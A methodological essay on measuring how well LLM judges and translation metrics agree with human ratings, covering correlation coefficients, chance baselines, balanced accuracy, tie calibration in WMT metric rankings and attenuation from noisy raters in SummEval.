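Pearson's r can depend too heavily on a few extreme ratings. In the same mix, the five answers rated 1 or 2 account for 63% of the total squared deviation of the human ratings from their average. A judge that scores those five correctly can get a high r while making many mistakes among the other 95, and one bad error among the five can lower r sharply. When the ratings are converted to midranks to compute Spearman's ρ, the same five answers account for only 28% of the total squared deviation.

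The effect can be much stronger on a wide scale. Suppose ten translation systems have average human scores of 71, 72 and so on up to 80 out of 100. A scorer matches the human average for the four worst systems, gives the next five one point too many, and gives the best system only 75, which puts it sixth. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are both 0.82, and Kendall's τ_b is 0.78. The researcher then adds a broken system that people and the scorer both rate 35. r rises to 0.99, although the scorer still puts the best system sixth. τ_b rises only to 0.82 and ρ to 0.86.

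Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat a warning from earlier translation research that such outliers are common and can inflate r and make it arbitrarily misleading. They favor counting how often a scorer picks the better of two systems. In the example, adding the broken system raises this share from 89% to 91%, so it also depends slightly on which systems the researcher includes.

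Wei and Jia also point out that even a scorer that gave each system its true quality score would get an r below 1, because human averages over a limited number of ratings contain error. The formula for restriction of range shows that this error lowers r most when the systems are close in quality. A low r among ten strong systems may therefore be due to noisy human averages as much as to a poor scorer.

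### Paper reviewers who correlate at 0.18

Some researchers respond to low correlations by counting how often two scores are close. Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *DeepInstructor*, a study of a system that scores research ideas. They use data from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rate papers in steps of two points. They took 112,001 pairs of reviewers who had rated the same paper and treated one reviewer in each pair as the judge and the other as the human. Spearman's ρ was only 0.18, yet 34% of the pairs gave the same rating and another 46% gave ratings two points apart. Pei and colleagues conclude that the share within two points, here 80%, is the more realistic measure and that ρ fails to capture how consistent reviewers are.

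But 80% is only impressive if unrelated ratings would be close much less often. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) lists how many reviews gave each rating at the previous year's conference, when the scale was 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Two of those 42,571 ratings drawn at random would be within two points of each other 66% of the time. A reviewer who gave every paper a 5 would be within two points of 83% of the ratings.

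We can estimate the chance rate for the 2026 scale from the differences between reviewers. If two sets of ratings have the same variance V and a correlation of r, the average squared difference between them is 2V(1 − r), or 2V if the ratings are unrelated. With r at 0.18, unrelated reviewers would have an average squared difference about 1.2 times the observed one. Fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the observed differences and widening it by that factor puts about 76% of unrelated pairs within two points.

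The reviewers' 80% is thus only about four percentage points better than chance. By chance, about 24% of pairs would be more than two points apart, compared with 20% for the real reviewers, a reduction of less than a fifth. This is a weak relationship, consistent with the ρ of 0.18. The share within two points is high mainly because most papers get middling ratings.

Pei and colleagues' second argument is that ρ was −0.60 among the pairs at least four points apart, which they consider misleading. However, they selected those pairs for their disagreement. If one reviewer in such a pair gave a high rating, the other must have given a much lower one, so this selection would produce a negative correlation for almost any raters. Two reviewers who picked 2, 4, 6 or 8 at random would have a correlation of −0.79 among their pairs at least four points apart.

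Unlike ρ, the share within two points can detect a judge that scores too high or too low throughout. In the same study, GPT-4o's scores were within two points of the experts' for 93% of ideas on feasibility but only 13% on significance. Pei and colleagues found that models rated most ideas as highly significant. But a judge that always gives a typical score also does well on this measure, so researchers who use it should also report the result for a constant score.

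### Judges whose own scores pile up

Judges' scores can bunch as much as human ratings do. When Pei and colleagues asked a model directly for novelty scores on a 10-point scale, 76% were 8 and 24% were 9. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar bunching in judges that rate one answer at a time. Two of its judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the answers that had lost a comparison, and ties were frequent.

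A narrow range of scores can lower a correlation because of rounding and chance variation between runs. The range alone has no effect, since r, ρ and τ_b do not depend on the unit of the scores. The 2025 study sampled ten scores for each answer and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. If a judge's scores for good and bad answers differ by only one point on average, a random change of one point can reverse their order.

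Averaging repeated scores can recover some of the lost detail. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from the two GPT-OSS models covered much of the scale, while those from the two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model. Son and colleagues then averaged 64 scores for each solution and measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one it was paired with, counting ties as half.

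The larger Qwen3 model got 69.5% by this measure, slightly more than the smaller GPT-OSS model (69.0%) and slightly less than the larger one (71.4%). So although its scores clustered near 10, their averages ordered solutions about as well as those of the models that used the whole scale. The clustering may matter more for researchers who take a single score per answer, as is common, because most pairs would then be tied. Printing a histogram of the judge's scores next to the one for the human ratings would show readers whether to expect many ties.

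### Balanced accuracy

If the aim is to describe the judge and not the sample, a researcher can measure its accuracy separately at each rating. For binary labels, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good answers labeled good and the share of bad answers labeled bad. Youden's J, an older measure from medical testing, contains the same information on a different scale:

J = share of good labeled good + share of bad labeled bad − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

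The judge at the start of this section has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.80, whether 50% or 95% of the answers are good. The correlation equals J times the standard deviation of the human labels, divided by that of the judge's labels. The two standard deviations are equal in the 50% sample. In the 95% sample, the judge labels 14% of the answers bad when only 5% are, so its labels vary more than the human ones and the correlation drops below J.

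Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the measure when developers use a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a share x of a model's answers are bad. The judge will label as bad

y = (share of bad labeled bad) × x + (share of good labeled bad) × (1 − x)

If two models differ in x by some amount, they differ in y by J times that amount. With the 90% judge, J is 0.8, so models that give 5% and 15% bad answers appear to give 14% and 22%, and the true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference, which makes it easier to detect.

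Collot and colleagues compare two real judges on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable answers. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Accuracy favors B, at 0.90 against 0.85, while J favors A, at 0.61 against 0.49. The correlations, which can be worked out from the published counts, hardly separate the judges:

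| Share of violations in the sample | r for judge A | r for judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 8.3% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The judges' order reverses in the last row, although neither judge has changed. A researcher who selects a judge by correlation could therefore pick A or B depending on how many violations the test set contains. B may still be the better choice if violations are rare and a person has to review every flagged answer, because its fewer false alarms may make up for the violations it misses.

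To test the general claim, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy picked out the one that ranked five models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. They did not test correlation as a way to choose. They drew the judges' rates of correct and false flags at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be larger or smaller among the competent judges that developers choose between.

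Balanced accuracy can be imprecise when one label is rare, because it depends heavily on the few answers with that label. Suppose a judge's true rate of recognizing bad answers is 90%. In a sample of 200 answers with ten bad ones, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of almost 0.10. Balanced accuracy also stays the same across mixes only if the judge's error rates do. If the bad answers in a new sample are harder to recognize, balanced accuracy will fall, as it should.

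Balanced accuracy has more serious limits on ordinal scales. With several ratings, it averages the share of answers the judge scores correctly at each human rating, and treats all errors as equally wrong. A judge that gives a 4 to every answer rated 5 loses as much as one that gives them all a 1. The judge must also use the human scale, or the researcher must first choose cut-off points for its scores. And since every rating has equal weight, two answers rated 1 can count for as much as 80 answers rated 5. In the earlier example with 100 answers, swapping a 1 and a 4 lowers balanced accuracy to 0.88, and the misjudged 1 accounts for 0.10 of that loss.

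Comparing answers in pairs avoids some of these problems. For each combination of two human ratings, such as 3 and 5, researchers can calculate how often the judge gives the higher score to the answer humans rated higher, counting ties as half. These shares do not depend on the mix, work with any scoring scale and distinguish small confusions from large ones. For the judge with an error variance of 0.5, they were 84% for ratings one apart and 98% for ratings two apart in every mix. But a five-point scale has ten combinations, and reducing them to one number requires weights. Weighting each combination by its number of pairs in the sample would make the result depend on the mix again.

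## Translation scorers and tied ratings at WMT 2022

A test that counts how often a judge gives the higher score to the better of two answers also needs a rule for pairs that people rated equal. Researchers who test translation scorers need such a rule because their human scores contain many ties. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that the choice of statistic could move the same scorer from first to fifteenth out of 18.

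### Error counts as human scores

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition between translation scorers. The organizers have several systems translate the same texts, collect human scores for the translations and rank the scorers by how well they match those scores. Each text is divided into segments, usually single sentences, and a segment corresponds to a prompt in chatbot evaluation. The 2022 data cover three language pairs, with 13 to 15 systems and roughly 1,300 to 1,900 segments per pair.

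The human scores come from expert translators, who mark every error and classify it by type and severity under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A minor error generally lowers the score by 1 point and a major one by 5, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. A translation without errors gets 0, the highest possible score. As translation systems improve, more translations reach that maximum, so the scores bunch at the top much as ratings of 5 do on a five-point scale.

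The table shows how often the experts gave the same score to two translations of the same segment.

| Language pair | Pairs with equal scores | Pairs in which both translations had no errors |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 53% | 40% |
| Chinese to English | 42% | 32% |
| English to Russian | 44% | 29% |

The shares of tied pairs fall to 34%, 26% and 22% when translations of different segments also count as pairs. An easy sentence gets many perfect translations, so ties are most common between translations of the same segment, which are the comparisons that matter for choosing the best output.

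The scorers differ even more in how often they give ties. Metric-X and COMET-22 are regression models trained on past human scores to predict a score with many decimals, and they tied about 1% of the English–German pairs. GEMBA is an LLM judge that prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a score, and its two versions tied 60% and 70% of the pairs. MaTESe, a smaller model that marks errors and adds up penalties as the experts do, tied 72%.

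### One scorer in 1st, 15th and 6th place

Deutsch and colleagues ranked the scorers with several statistics, each computed within each segment and then averaged across segments. The table shows some of the English–German results, with ranks in parentheses. The last row is an artificial scorer that gives every translation the same score.

| Scorer | τ_b | 2010 variant of τ | Calibrated pairwise accuracy |
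|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| Constant score | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

WMT used τ_b in 2021 and 2022. It used the 2010 variant from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020. In the notation introduced for τ_b, where Tx counts the pairs that only the scorer ties, the 2010 variant is

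(C − D − Tx) / (C + D + Tx)

This formula excludes pairs that the experts tied. If a scorer ties any other pair, the formula penalizes it as much as if it had reversed the order. A scorer could therefore raise its coefficient by breaking its ties at random, since about half of them would be broken correctly. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with MaTESe, and its coefficient rose from −0.459 to about 0.15.

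The published coefficients also show how GEMBA-GPT-4 scored the pairs that the experts had ordered. From 2014 to 2016 WMT used (C − D)/(C + D + Tx). The 2010 variant is the same except that it also subtracts Tx in the numerator, so subtracting the 2010 coefficient from the later one gives the share of those pairs that the scorer tied. GEMBA-GPT-4 had 0.237 on the later variant and −0.367 on the 2010 one, which means it tied about 60% of the pairs, ordered 32% correctly and reversed 8%. Metric-X ordered 69% correctly, reversed 31% and tied almost none.

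This explains most of the change in the ranking. A tie lowers τ_b less than a reversal does, and GEMBA-GPT-4 made few reversals. The 2010 variant counts GEMBA-GPT-4's many ties as errors. GEMBA-GPT-4 also tied almost 80% of the pairs that the experts tied, but neither coefficient counts these agreements as correct.

Which scorer is better depends on the use. A developer who must pick one of two translations, and tosses a coin when the scorer ties them, would pick the one the experts preferred about 62% of the time with GEMBA-GPT-4 and 69% with Metric-X. But GEMBA-GPT-4 might suit a developer who wants to act only on clear differences, because when the experts preferred one translation and GEMBA-GPT-4 didn't tie the pair, it agreed with them about four times in five.

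### How undefined correlations raise an average

The way researchers average within-segment coefficients also helped GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe under τ_b. If a scorer gives all translations of a segment the same score, τ_b, Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are all undefined for that segment, and in practice researchers leave it out of the average.

A scorer can therefore raise its average correlation by tying answers that are hard to order. Suppose a judge's coefficients on three prompts are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, which average 0.4. If the judge gave every answer to the third prompt the same score, that prompt would drop out and the average would rise to 0.7, even though the judge would provide less information.

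This affected the WMT comparison. MaTESe's τ_b of 0.281 was averaged over 773 segments, and Metric-X's 0.270 over 1,133. On the 773 segments where both had a coefficient, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately by dividing Metric-X's range into a few equal intervals and replacing each score with the number of its interval. The average τ_b rose sharply, but it covered fewer segments.

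Counting an undefined coefficient as zero stops this kind of gain, but it would also lower the average of a scorer that correctly tied translations the experts had scored equally or nearly equally. At a minimum, a paper that reports within-prompt correlations should state how many prompts each average covers. Two judges can be compared only on the prompts where both have a coefficient, and even that comparison leaves out the prompts where one of them gave every answer the same score.

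### Pairwise accuracy with ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose to count a correctly predicted tie as a success. Let Txz be the number of pairs that both the human and the scorer tie, and Tz the number that only the human ties. Their pairwise accuracy with ties is

acc_eq = (C + Txz) / (C + D + Tx + Tz + Txz)

acc_eq divides by the total number of pairs, so it is the share of pairs that the scorer either orders as the human did or correctly scores as tied. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is defined even when all the scores are the same, so no prompt is excluded.

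In the earlier example, a person rated ten answers, giving eight 5s, one 4 and one 3. Judge A scored them on a scale from 0 to 100 and put them all in the right order, while judge B copied the human ratings but swapped the 4 and the 3. The ten answers form 45 pairs. The person tied the 28 pairs of 5s and ordered the other 17.

Judge A correctly orders all 17 pairs that the person did not tie, but it never gives a tie, so its acc_eq is 17/45, or 0.38. Judge B ties the same 28 pairs as the person and correctly orders 16 of the other 17, so its acc_eq is 44/45, or 0.98. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would get 28/45, or 0.62, which is higher than judge A's score.

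The same thing happened in the WMT data, where plain acc_eq ranked the constant scorer fourth on English–German, with 0.534, and Metric-X eleventh, with 0.325. Deutsch and colleagues therefore do not use acc_eq alone for scorers that rarely give ties.

### Tie calibration step by step

Their remedy is tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold. The researcher finds the threshold as follows:

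1. List all pairs of answers and sort them by the difference between the judge's two scores.
2. Start with a threshold of zero, so that only identical scores count as ties, and compute acc_eq.
3. Raise the threshold to the next difference in the list, count the pairs with that difference as ties and compute acc_eq again.
4. Repeat until every pair is tied, then keep the threshold that gave the highest acc_eq.

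For a within-prompt comparison, the list contains only pairs of answers to the same prompt, and one threshold applies to the whole dataset. When there are many pairs, the search can use a random sample. Deutsch and colleagues found that a 10% sample gave nearly the same accuracy.

Judge A scored the eight 5s at 60, 65 and so on up to 95, the 4 at 45 and the 3 at 20. The search goes through these thresholds:

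| Threshold | Human ties that A also ties (of 28) | Other pairs in the right order (of 17) | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17/45 |
| 5 | 7 | 17 | 24/45 |
| 10 | 13 | 17 | 30/45 |
| 15 | 18 | 16 | 34/45 |
| 20 | 22 | 15 | 37/45 |
| 25 | 25 | 13 | 38/45 |
| 30 | 27 | 12 | 39/45 |
| 35 | 28 | 11 | 39/45 |
| 40 | 28 | 9 | 37/45 |

The best result is 39/45, or 0.87. Up to a threshold of 10, calibration only adds correct ties. Above that, it also ties answers that the person rated differently, such as the one rated 4 that the judge scored 45 and the lowest-scoring one rated 5, at 60. Judge B stays at 44/45 because any threshold high enough to change its ties would merge different ratings.

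Judge B has the higher acc_eq both before and after calibration, but on the 17 pairs that the person did not tie, judge A gets all 17 right and B gets 16. Which result to trust and whether A deserves its low ρ both depend on whether the eight answers rated 5 are really equally good. If they are not, only the 17 untied pairs can show whether a judge is right.

Deutsch and colleagues use a similar example with six translations. One scorer swaps the two worst translations and correctly ties the other four, while a second scorer orders everything correctly but gives no ties. The scorers' τ_b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, but their acc_eq values are 0.93 and 0.60. Deutsch and colleagues count this in favor of acc_eq, which is reasonable only if the four tied translations are equally good.

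A researcher can avoid part of this problem by reporting results for ties and orderings separately. Deutsch and colleagues define precision and recall for each. Recall for ties is the share of human ties that the scorer also ties, and recall for orderings is the share of human orderings that it reproduces. After calibration with a threshold of 30, judge A has a recall of 27/28 for ties but 12/17 for orderings. On English–German, COMET-22 was also better at predicting ties than at ordering the other pairs at almost every threshold.

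### One threshold for the whole scale

Calibration assumes that a given difference in scores means the same everywhere on the scale. This assumption fails for judge A. The person's 3 and 4 are 25 points apart in A's scores, while two answers the person rated 5 can be 35 points apart, so no single threshold can separate the first pair and tie the second. Cutting A's scale at 30 and 50 reproduces every human rating and would give 45/45, so the six pairs that A still gets wrong after calibration are due to the calibration method.

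A threshold on differences can also produce inconsistent ties. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first and third do not tie, so the answers cannot be ranked consistently. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They tried a threshold on relative differences instead and found little change in their results.

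With Metric-X on Chinese–English, calibration mostly introduced ties between translations with high scores. This fits the data, since most of the experts' ties were between perfect translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first choosing a score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating the remaining pairs. For ordinal ratings, the equivalent would be to choose cut points that convert the judge's scores into human ratings. But choosing cut points on the test answers would overstate the judge's agreement with human raters, especially if there are several cut points.

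### Thresholds that do not transfer

The same concern applies to the single threshold, which Deutsch and colleagues choose on the same data they use to rank the scorers. They used the scorer BLEURT-20 to check whether a threshold from one year would work in another. On English–German, the best threshold changed by 0.03 between 2021 and 2022, and using the other year's threshold changed acc_eq by about 2% of its value.

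For Chinese–English, the thresholds chosen on the 2021 data worked poorly on the 2022 data. Experts tied 23% of the pairs in 2021 and just over 40% in 2022. Predicting a tie almost never helped on the 2021 data, so the best threshold there was close to zero. Because the best threshold depends on the mix of human scores as well as on the scorer, a developer cannot treat it as a fixed margin below which differences between the scorer's ratings are meaningless.

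Deutsch and colleagues argue that the comparison between scorers is still fair because every scorer gets its best threshold on the same data. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) show that some scorers benefit from this more than others.

### An advantage for scorers without ties

Perrella and colleagues took two scorers with few possible values, MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM (a GPT-4-based judge that lists errors as the experts do). They made a second version of each by adding random noise to every score. The noise was too small to reorder different scores, so all it did was break ties at random. The noisy versions contained no new information about quality, so a fair test should not rank them above the originals.

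The researchers then removed some tied or untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese–English data to vary the share of human ties. When that share was low, the noisy versions clearly beat the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have come second among the scorers in the test, and the original would have come second to last.

This happens because calibration can add ties but cannot remove them. With the noisy version, a threshold slightly larger than the noise restores the original ties, while a threshold of zero leaves them broken, and calibration uses whichever gives higher accuracy. The original scorer's ties remain even when they are wrong.

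Breaking a scorer's ties at random raises its accuracy if the human also tied less than a third of those pairs. If the human tied a share q of them, breaking the ties loses q in correct ties and gains half of the rest, (1 − q)/2, and the two are equal when q is one third. For GEMBA-GPT-4 on the 2022 English–German data, q was about 60%, so breaking its ties at random would not have raised its accuracy there.

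But Perrella and colleagues note that equal results for the noisy and original versions would not prove the test fair. Unlike random noise, a regression scorer's small differences can contain information, and calibration can adjust its threshold in much finer steps. In their experiment, the best threshold for the two scorers with few values stayed at zero until 39% of the human pairs were tied, while the other scorers' thresholds changed steadily.

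Choosing the threshold on separate data does not solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues chose it on a fifth of the test set, varying the share of ties in that fifth and leaving the other four fifths unchanged. Scorers with continuous output did worse when the share of ties differed greatly between the two parts, so the ranking depended on how similar the parts were. They still prefer separate data to choosing the threshold on the test set itself, because a threshold chosen on separate data cannot fit the test set's ties exactly. They also suggest setting fixed score ranges within which differences do not matter, based on what those differences mean to people.

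*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites this criticism as a reason to avoid segment-level accuracy altogether, and instead compares average scores per system, where ties are rare. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) also uses system averages. These averages are a sensible choice for ranking translation systems, but they cannot show whether a scorer picks the better of two translations.

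### The high score of a constant scorer

The calibrated scores in the 2022 ranking are also close together. On English–German, the best scorer got 0.605 and the constant scorer got 0.534, the share of pairs that the experts tied. Any scorer calibrated on the test set gets at least 0.534, because a large enough threshold ties every pair. A scorer called REUSE ordered translations slightly worse than chance, with a τ_b of −0.074, but its calibrated accuracy was also 0.534.

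Without that baseline, a reader could take Metric-X, at 0.605, for a poor scorer and REUSE, at 0.534, for a mediocre one. The baseline varies with the rating mix, and in a large pooled sample it equals Σp², where p is the share of answers at each rating. It is 0.20 when the five ratings are equally common and 0.65 when 80% of the answers have a 5 and the rest have the shares used earlier. Accuracies from two datasets are therefore no more comparable than correlations are, and a paper that reports acc_eq should also report the constant scorer's result.

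### Expert error counts and five-point ratings

Whether to reward ties depends on how reliable the human ties are. Deutsch and colleagues trust them because experts produced the scores. When an expert has searched two translations for errors and found none, it is reasonable to call them equal. In earlier years, crowd workers rated translations from 0 to 100, and the organizers sometimes left out pairs with similar scores because they considered the ranking within those pairs unreliable.

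The argument is weaker for the other ties. In about a quarter of the tied English–German pairs, both translations contained errors, and their penalties added up to the same total. Five minor errors carry the same penalty as one major error, but a reader may not find the two translations equally good. The number of ties also depends on the scoring rule. When Deutsch and colleagues divided the English–Russian penalties by translation length, the share of tied pairs fell from 44% to 37%. The general pattern in their results stayed the same, since perfect translations remain tied under either rule.

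A tie on a 1 to 5 scale is weaker evidence of equal quality than a tie between two error-free translations. Two answers rated 4 may still differ in quality, as the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons suggested, so acc_eq may penalize a judge for finding real differences.

With such data, it is safest to report the judge's accuracy on pairs where people rated one answer higher, counting its ties as half correct, and to report separately how often it ties pairs that people rated equally. If those ties matter, for instance to a developer who wants to know when two answers are interchangeable, researchers could ask people directly whether they have a preference.

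### WMT since 2022

WMT adopted acc_eq with tie calibration for its segment-level ranking in 2023 and still used it in 2025. That year, Lavie and colleagues compared only translations of the same segment, as Perrella and colleagues had recommended. For system averages, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence that one system is better than another when calculated from human scores and from the scorer's scores.

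The human scoring had changed, however. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked errors and then set a slider between 0% and 100%, which produced fewer ties. The 2025 test included a scorer that sees only the source text, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score and is correct only when people also tied them. Its accuracy averaged 0.193 over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, which means people tied about 19% of the pairs of translations.

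With so few human ties, calibrated acc_eq can severely penalize LLM judges that give many ties. Claude 4 came close to the top on system averages, with 0.833, but its segment-level accuracy was only 0.352. A scorer that ordered translations at random and never gave ties would get about 0.40, half of the 81% of pairs that people did not tie. Claude 4 is unlikely to order translations worse than chance and still rank systems so well. It probably tied many pairs that people had ordered, though missing scores could have a similar effect.

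GPT-4.1 shows a milder version of the same pattern, with 0.849 on system averages and 0.489 on segments. The best segment-level results came from much simpler scorers with continuous output. One of these, chrF, counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, and it got 0.554. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and mention the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages as possible causes. Ties may explain part of the gap between chrF and the LLM judges, but they don't explain why chrF also beat COMET-22, which rarely gives ties. Reporting each judge's share of ties would help separate their effect from other causes.

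The 2026 ranking is based on "correlations" with human scores, for segments and for systems, but the task overview does not name a coefficient (WMT, 2026). The measure could still be acc_eq, since the 2025 report also lists its accuracies under "Corr". The human scores again run from 0 to 100, and annotators again mark errors before scoring (WMT, 2026, score prediction page).

IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for spoken language, uses τ_b within segments, which brings back the problem of undefined coefficients. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating the sizes of score differences instead.

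In 2026, WMT also added a task in which systems predict only whether a translation is free of errors. This suits the most trustworthy ties in the MQM data, those between two perfect translations, and needs no threshold on score differences. But WMT ranks the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient. Like any correlation between binary labels, it changes with the share of error-free translations even when a system's error rates stay the same.

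## Summary ratings on which the human raters disagree

Human ratings also contain error, because people disagree about the same text. This error limits the correlation any judge can reach and complicates comparing a judge with a person. SummEval, with three expert ratings for each of 1,600 summaries, shows both effects.

### How noisy ratings limit a correlation

Write a human rating as T + e. T is the average rating that a large pool of raters would give the text, and e is one rater's error, which averages zero and is unrelated to T. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from T:

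R = Var T / (Var T + Var e)

A perfect judge would give every text its T. The earlier formula for a judge's extra detail then applies in reverse, because the extra variation is now in the human ratings:

r = √( Var T / (Var T + Var e) ) = √R

Statisticians call this loss of correlation "attenuation". Averaging the ratings of k people divides the error variance by k and raises the reliability from R to kR/(1 + (k − 1)R).

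The SummEval experts' ratings of relevance have a Krippendorff's α of 0.40. This agreement coefficient is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If 0.40 is roughly the reliability of one expert, the average of three has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and a perfect judge would correlate with that average at r = √0.67 = 0.82.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives a second benchmark, for a judge whose errors are as large as one person's. Such a judge's correlation with the experts' average would be √(0.40 × 0.67) = 0.52. Two experts would correlate with each other at only 0.40, because each one's score is a single noisy rating. A judge that correlates with the average at 0.45 would therefore exceed the correlation between two experts but do worse than a fourth expert compared with the same average.

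This happened with an essay scorer that Uto tested on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. Uto measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is close to r when two sets of scores have the same mean and spread. The scorer averaged 0.54 over six traits, higher than the 0.50 that two human raters averaged with each other. But a scorer with as much error as one human rater would get 0.58, and a scorer with no error would get 0.82.

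The formula can be checked against data from a study of spoken English, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). One rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371, and the average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. The predicted correlation between one rater and the average was 0.60, and the measured one was 0.62. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) cites the same theory but gives the upper bound as the reliability itself rather than its square root. That would set the limit for SummEval relevance at 0.67, which is too low.

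Attenuation can also make a judge look worse on some criteria than on others. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025), three people rated each of 5,364 chatbot answers on six criteria. LLM judges correlated better with the human average on the criteria where people agreed more. *Play Favorites* interprets this as a sign that the same criteria are hard for people and models. But a judge that was equally good on every criterion would show the same pattern, because the highest possible correlation rises with α. Average α was 0.28 over all criteria and reached 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. By the formulas above, the highest possible correlation is 0.73 when α is 0.28 and 0.85 when α is 0.47.

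*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) similarly concludes that human disagreement measures difficulty. Its judge scored 0.755 on yes-or-no labels when only two of five people agreed on a label and 0.80 when three or four did. The difference could also arise because a label chosen by only two of five people is a less reliable standard.

A low correlation can come from the judge rather than from rater noise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Their average rating has almost no random error, so a poor correlation with it must be due to the judge.

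The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which is doubtful for SummEval. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) describes two rounds of expert rating. In the second, experts could see each other's scores and reconsidered ratings that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. Over the whole dataset, α rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that gain came from correcting mistakes, but some may have come from experts adjusting their scores toward each other's. As Uto notes, averaging does not remove errors that raters share, so the true limit may be below 0.82.

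High reliability also does not show that raters are measuring the right thing. SummEval's crowd workers agreed with one another (α = 0.49) slightly more than the experts did in their first round, but the crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'.

### Three judges on the same summaries

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the SummEval experts with three LLM judges: the GPT-4 version of G-Eval, Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each judge rated every summary 20 times on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper usually compares the median of those 20 ratings with the median of the three expert ratings.

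On relevance, G-Eval had an α of 0.25 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.53. By common rules of thumb, that α is unacceptable and that ρ is moderate. The two can differ because α falls when a judge's ratings differ from the experts', even if it puts the summaries in a similar order. Sonnet had a higher α than G-Eval (0.35) but a lower ρ (0.39), so which judge looks better depends on the coefficient.

Using averages instead of medians also changes the result. On the relevance ratings where all three experts agreed, Sonnet's ρ rose from 0.49 to 0.60. The experts' median and average are identical on these summaries, so the change comes entirely from how the judge's ratings are summarized. Suppose Sonnet rated one summary 3 eleven times and 4 nine times, and another 3 nineteen times and 2 once. Both medians are 3, but the averages are 3.45 and 2.95. The median discards this difference, and the higher ρ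 suggests that some of the discarded information was useful. Averages gave a higher ρ for all three judges on both coherence and relevance, whichever subset of summaries was used. Elangovan and colleagues ask which number better represents the data.

A moderate correlation can also hide a judge's failure to use the whole scale. Mistral had an α of 0.49 and a ρ of 0.56 on coherence. Elangovan and colleagues grouped the summaries by the experts' median rating and plotted the experts' and Mistral's ratings for each group. Mistral never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of summaries. It also favored 3 when the experts' median was 2 or 4. A developer who kept only summaries that Mistral rated 5 would keep almost none. If Mistral ranks the summaries well, the developer could fix this by lowering the cutoff, but couldn't tell from either coefficient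 that the cutoff was too high.

When experts disagree, the choice of human reference also affects the results. The researchers also compared the judges with a single expert's ratings instead of the experts' median. They report this comparison twice, with different values, probably because they drew the expert at random each time. On the relevance ratings where all three experts differed, Sonnet had the highest ρ in one version (0.22) and G-Eval in the other (0.31). With about 300 summaries in this subset, such differences between judges are mostly noise.

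### Splitting the summaries by human agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for texts on which people agree and texts on which they disagree. For SummEval, they split the summaries by how many of the three experts gave the median rating. The table leaves out the largest group, where exactly two experts gave it. The judges' values are in the order G-Eval, Mistral, Sonnet.

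| Expert ratings | Share of summaries | Experts' α | Judges' α | Judges' ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all | 100% | 0.55 | 0.31, 0.49, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.56, 0.34 |
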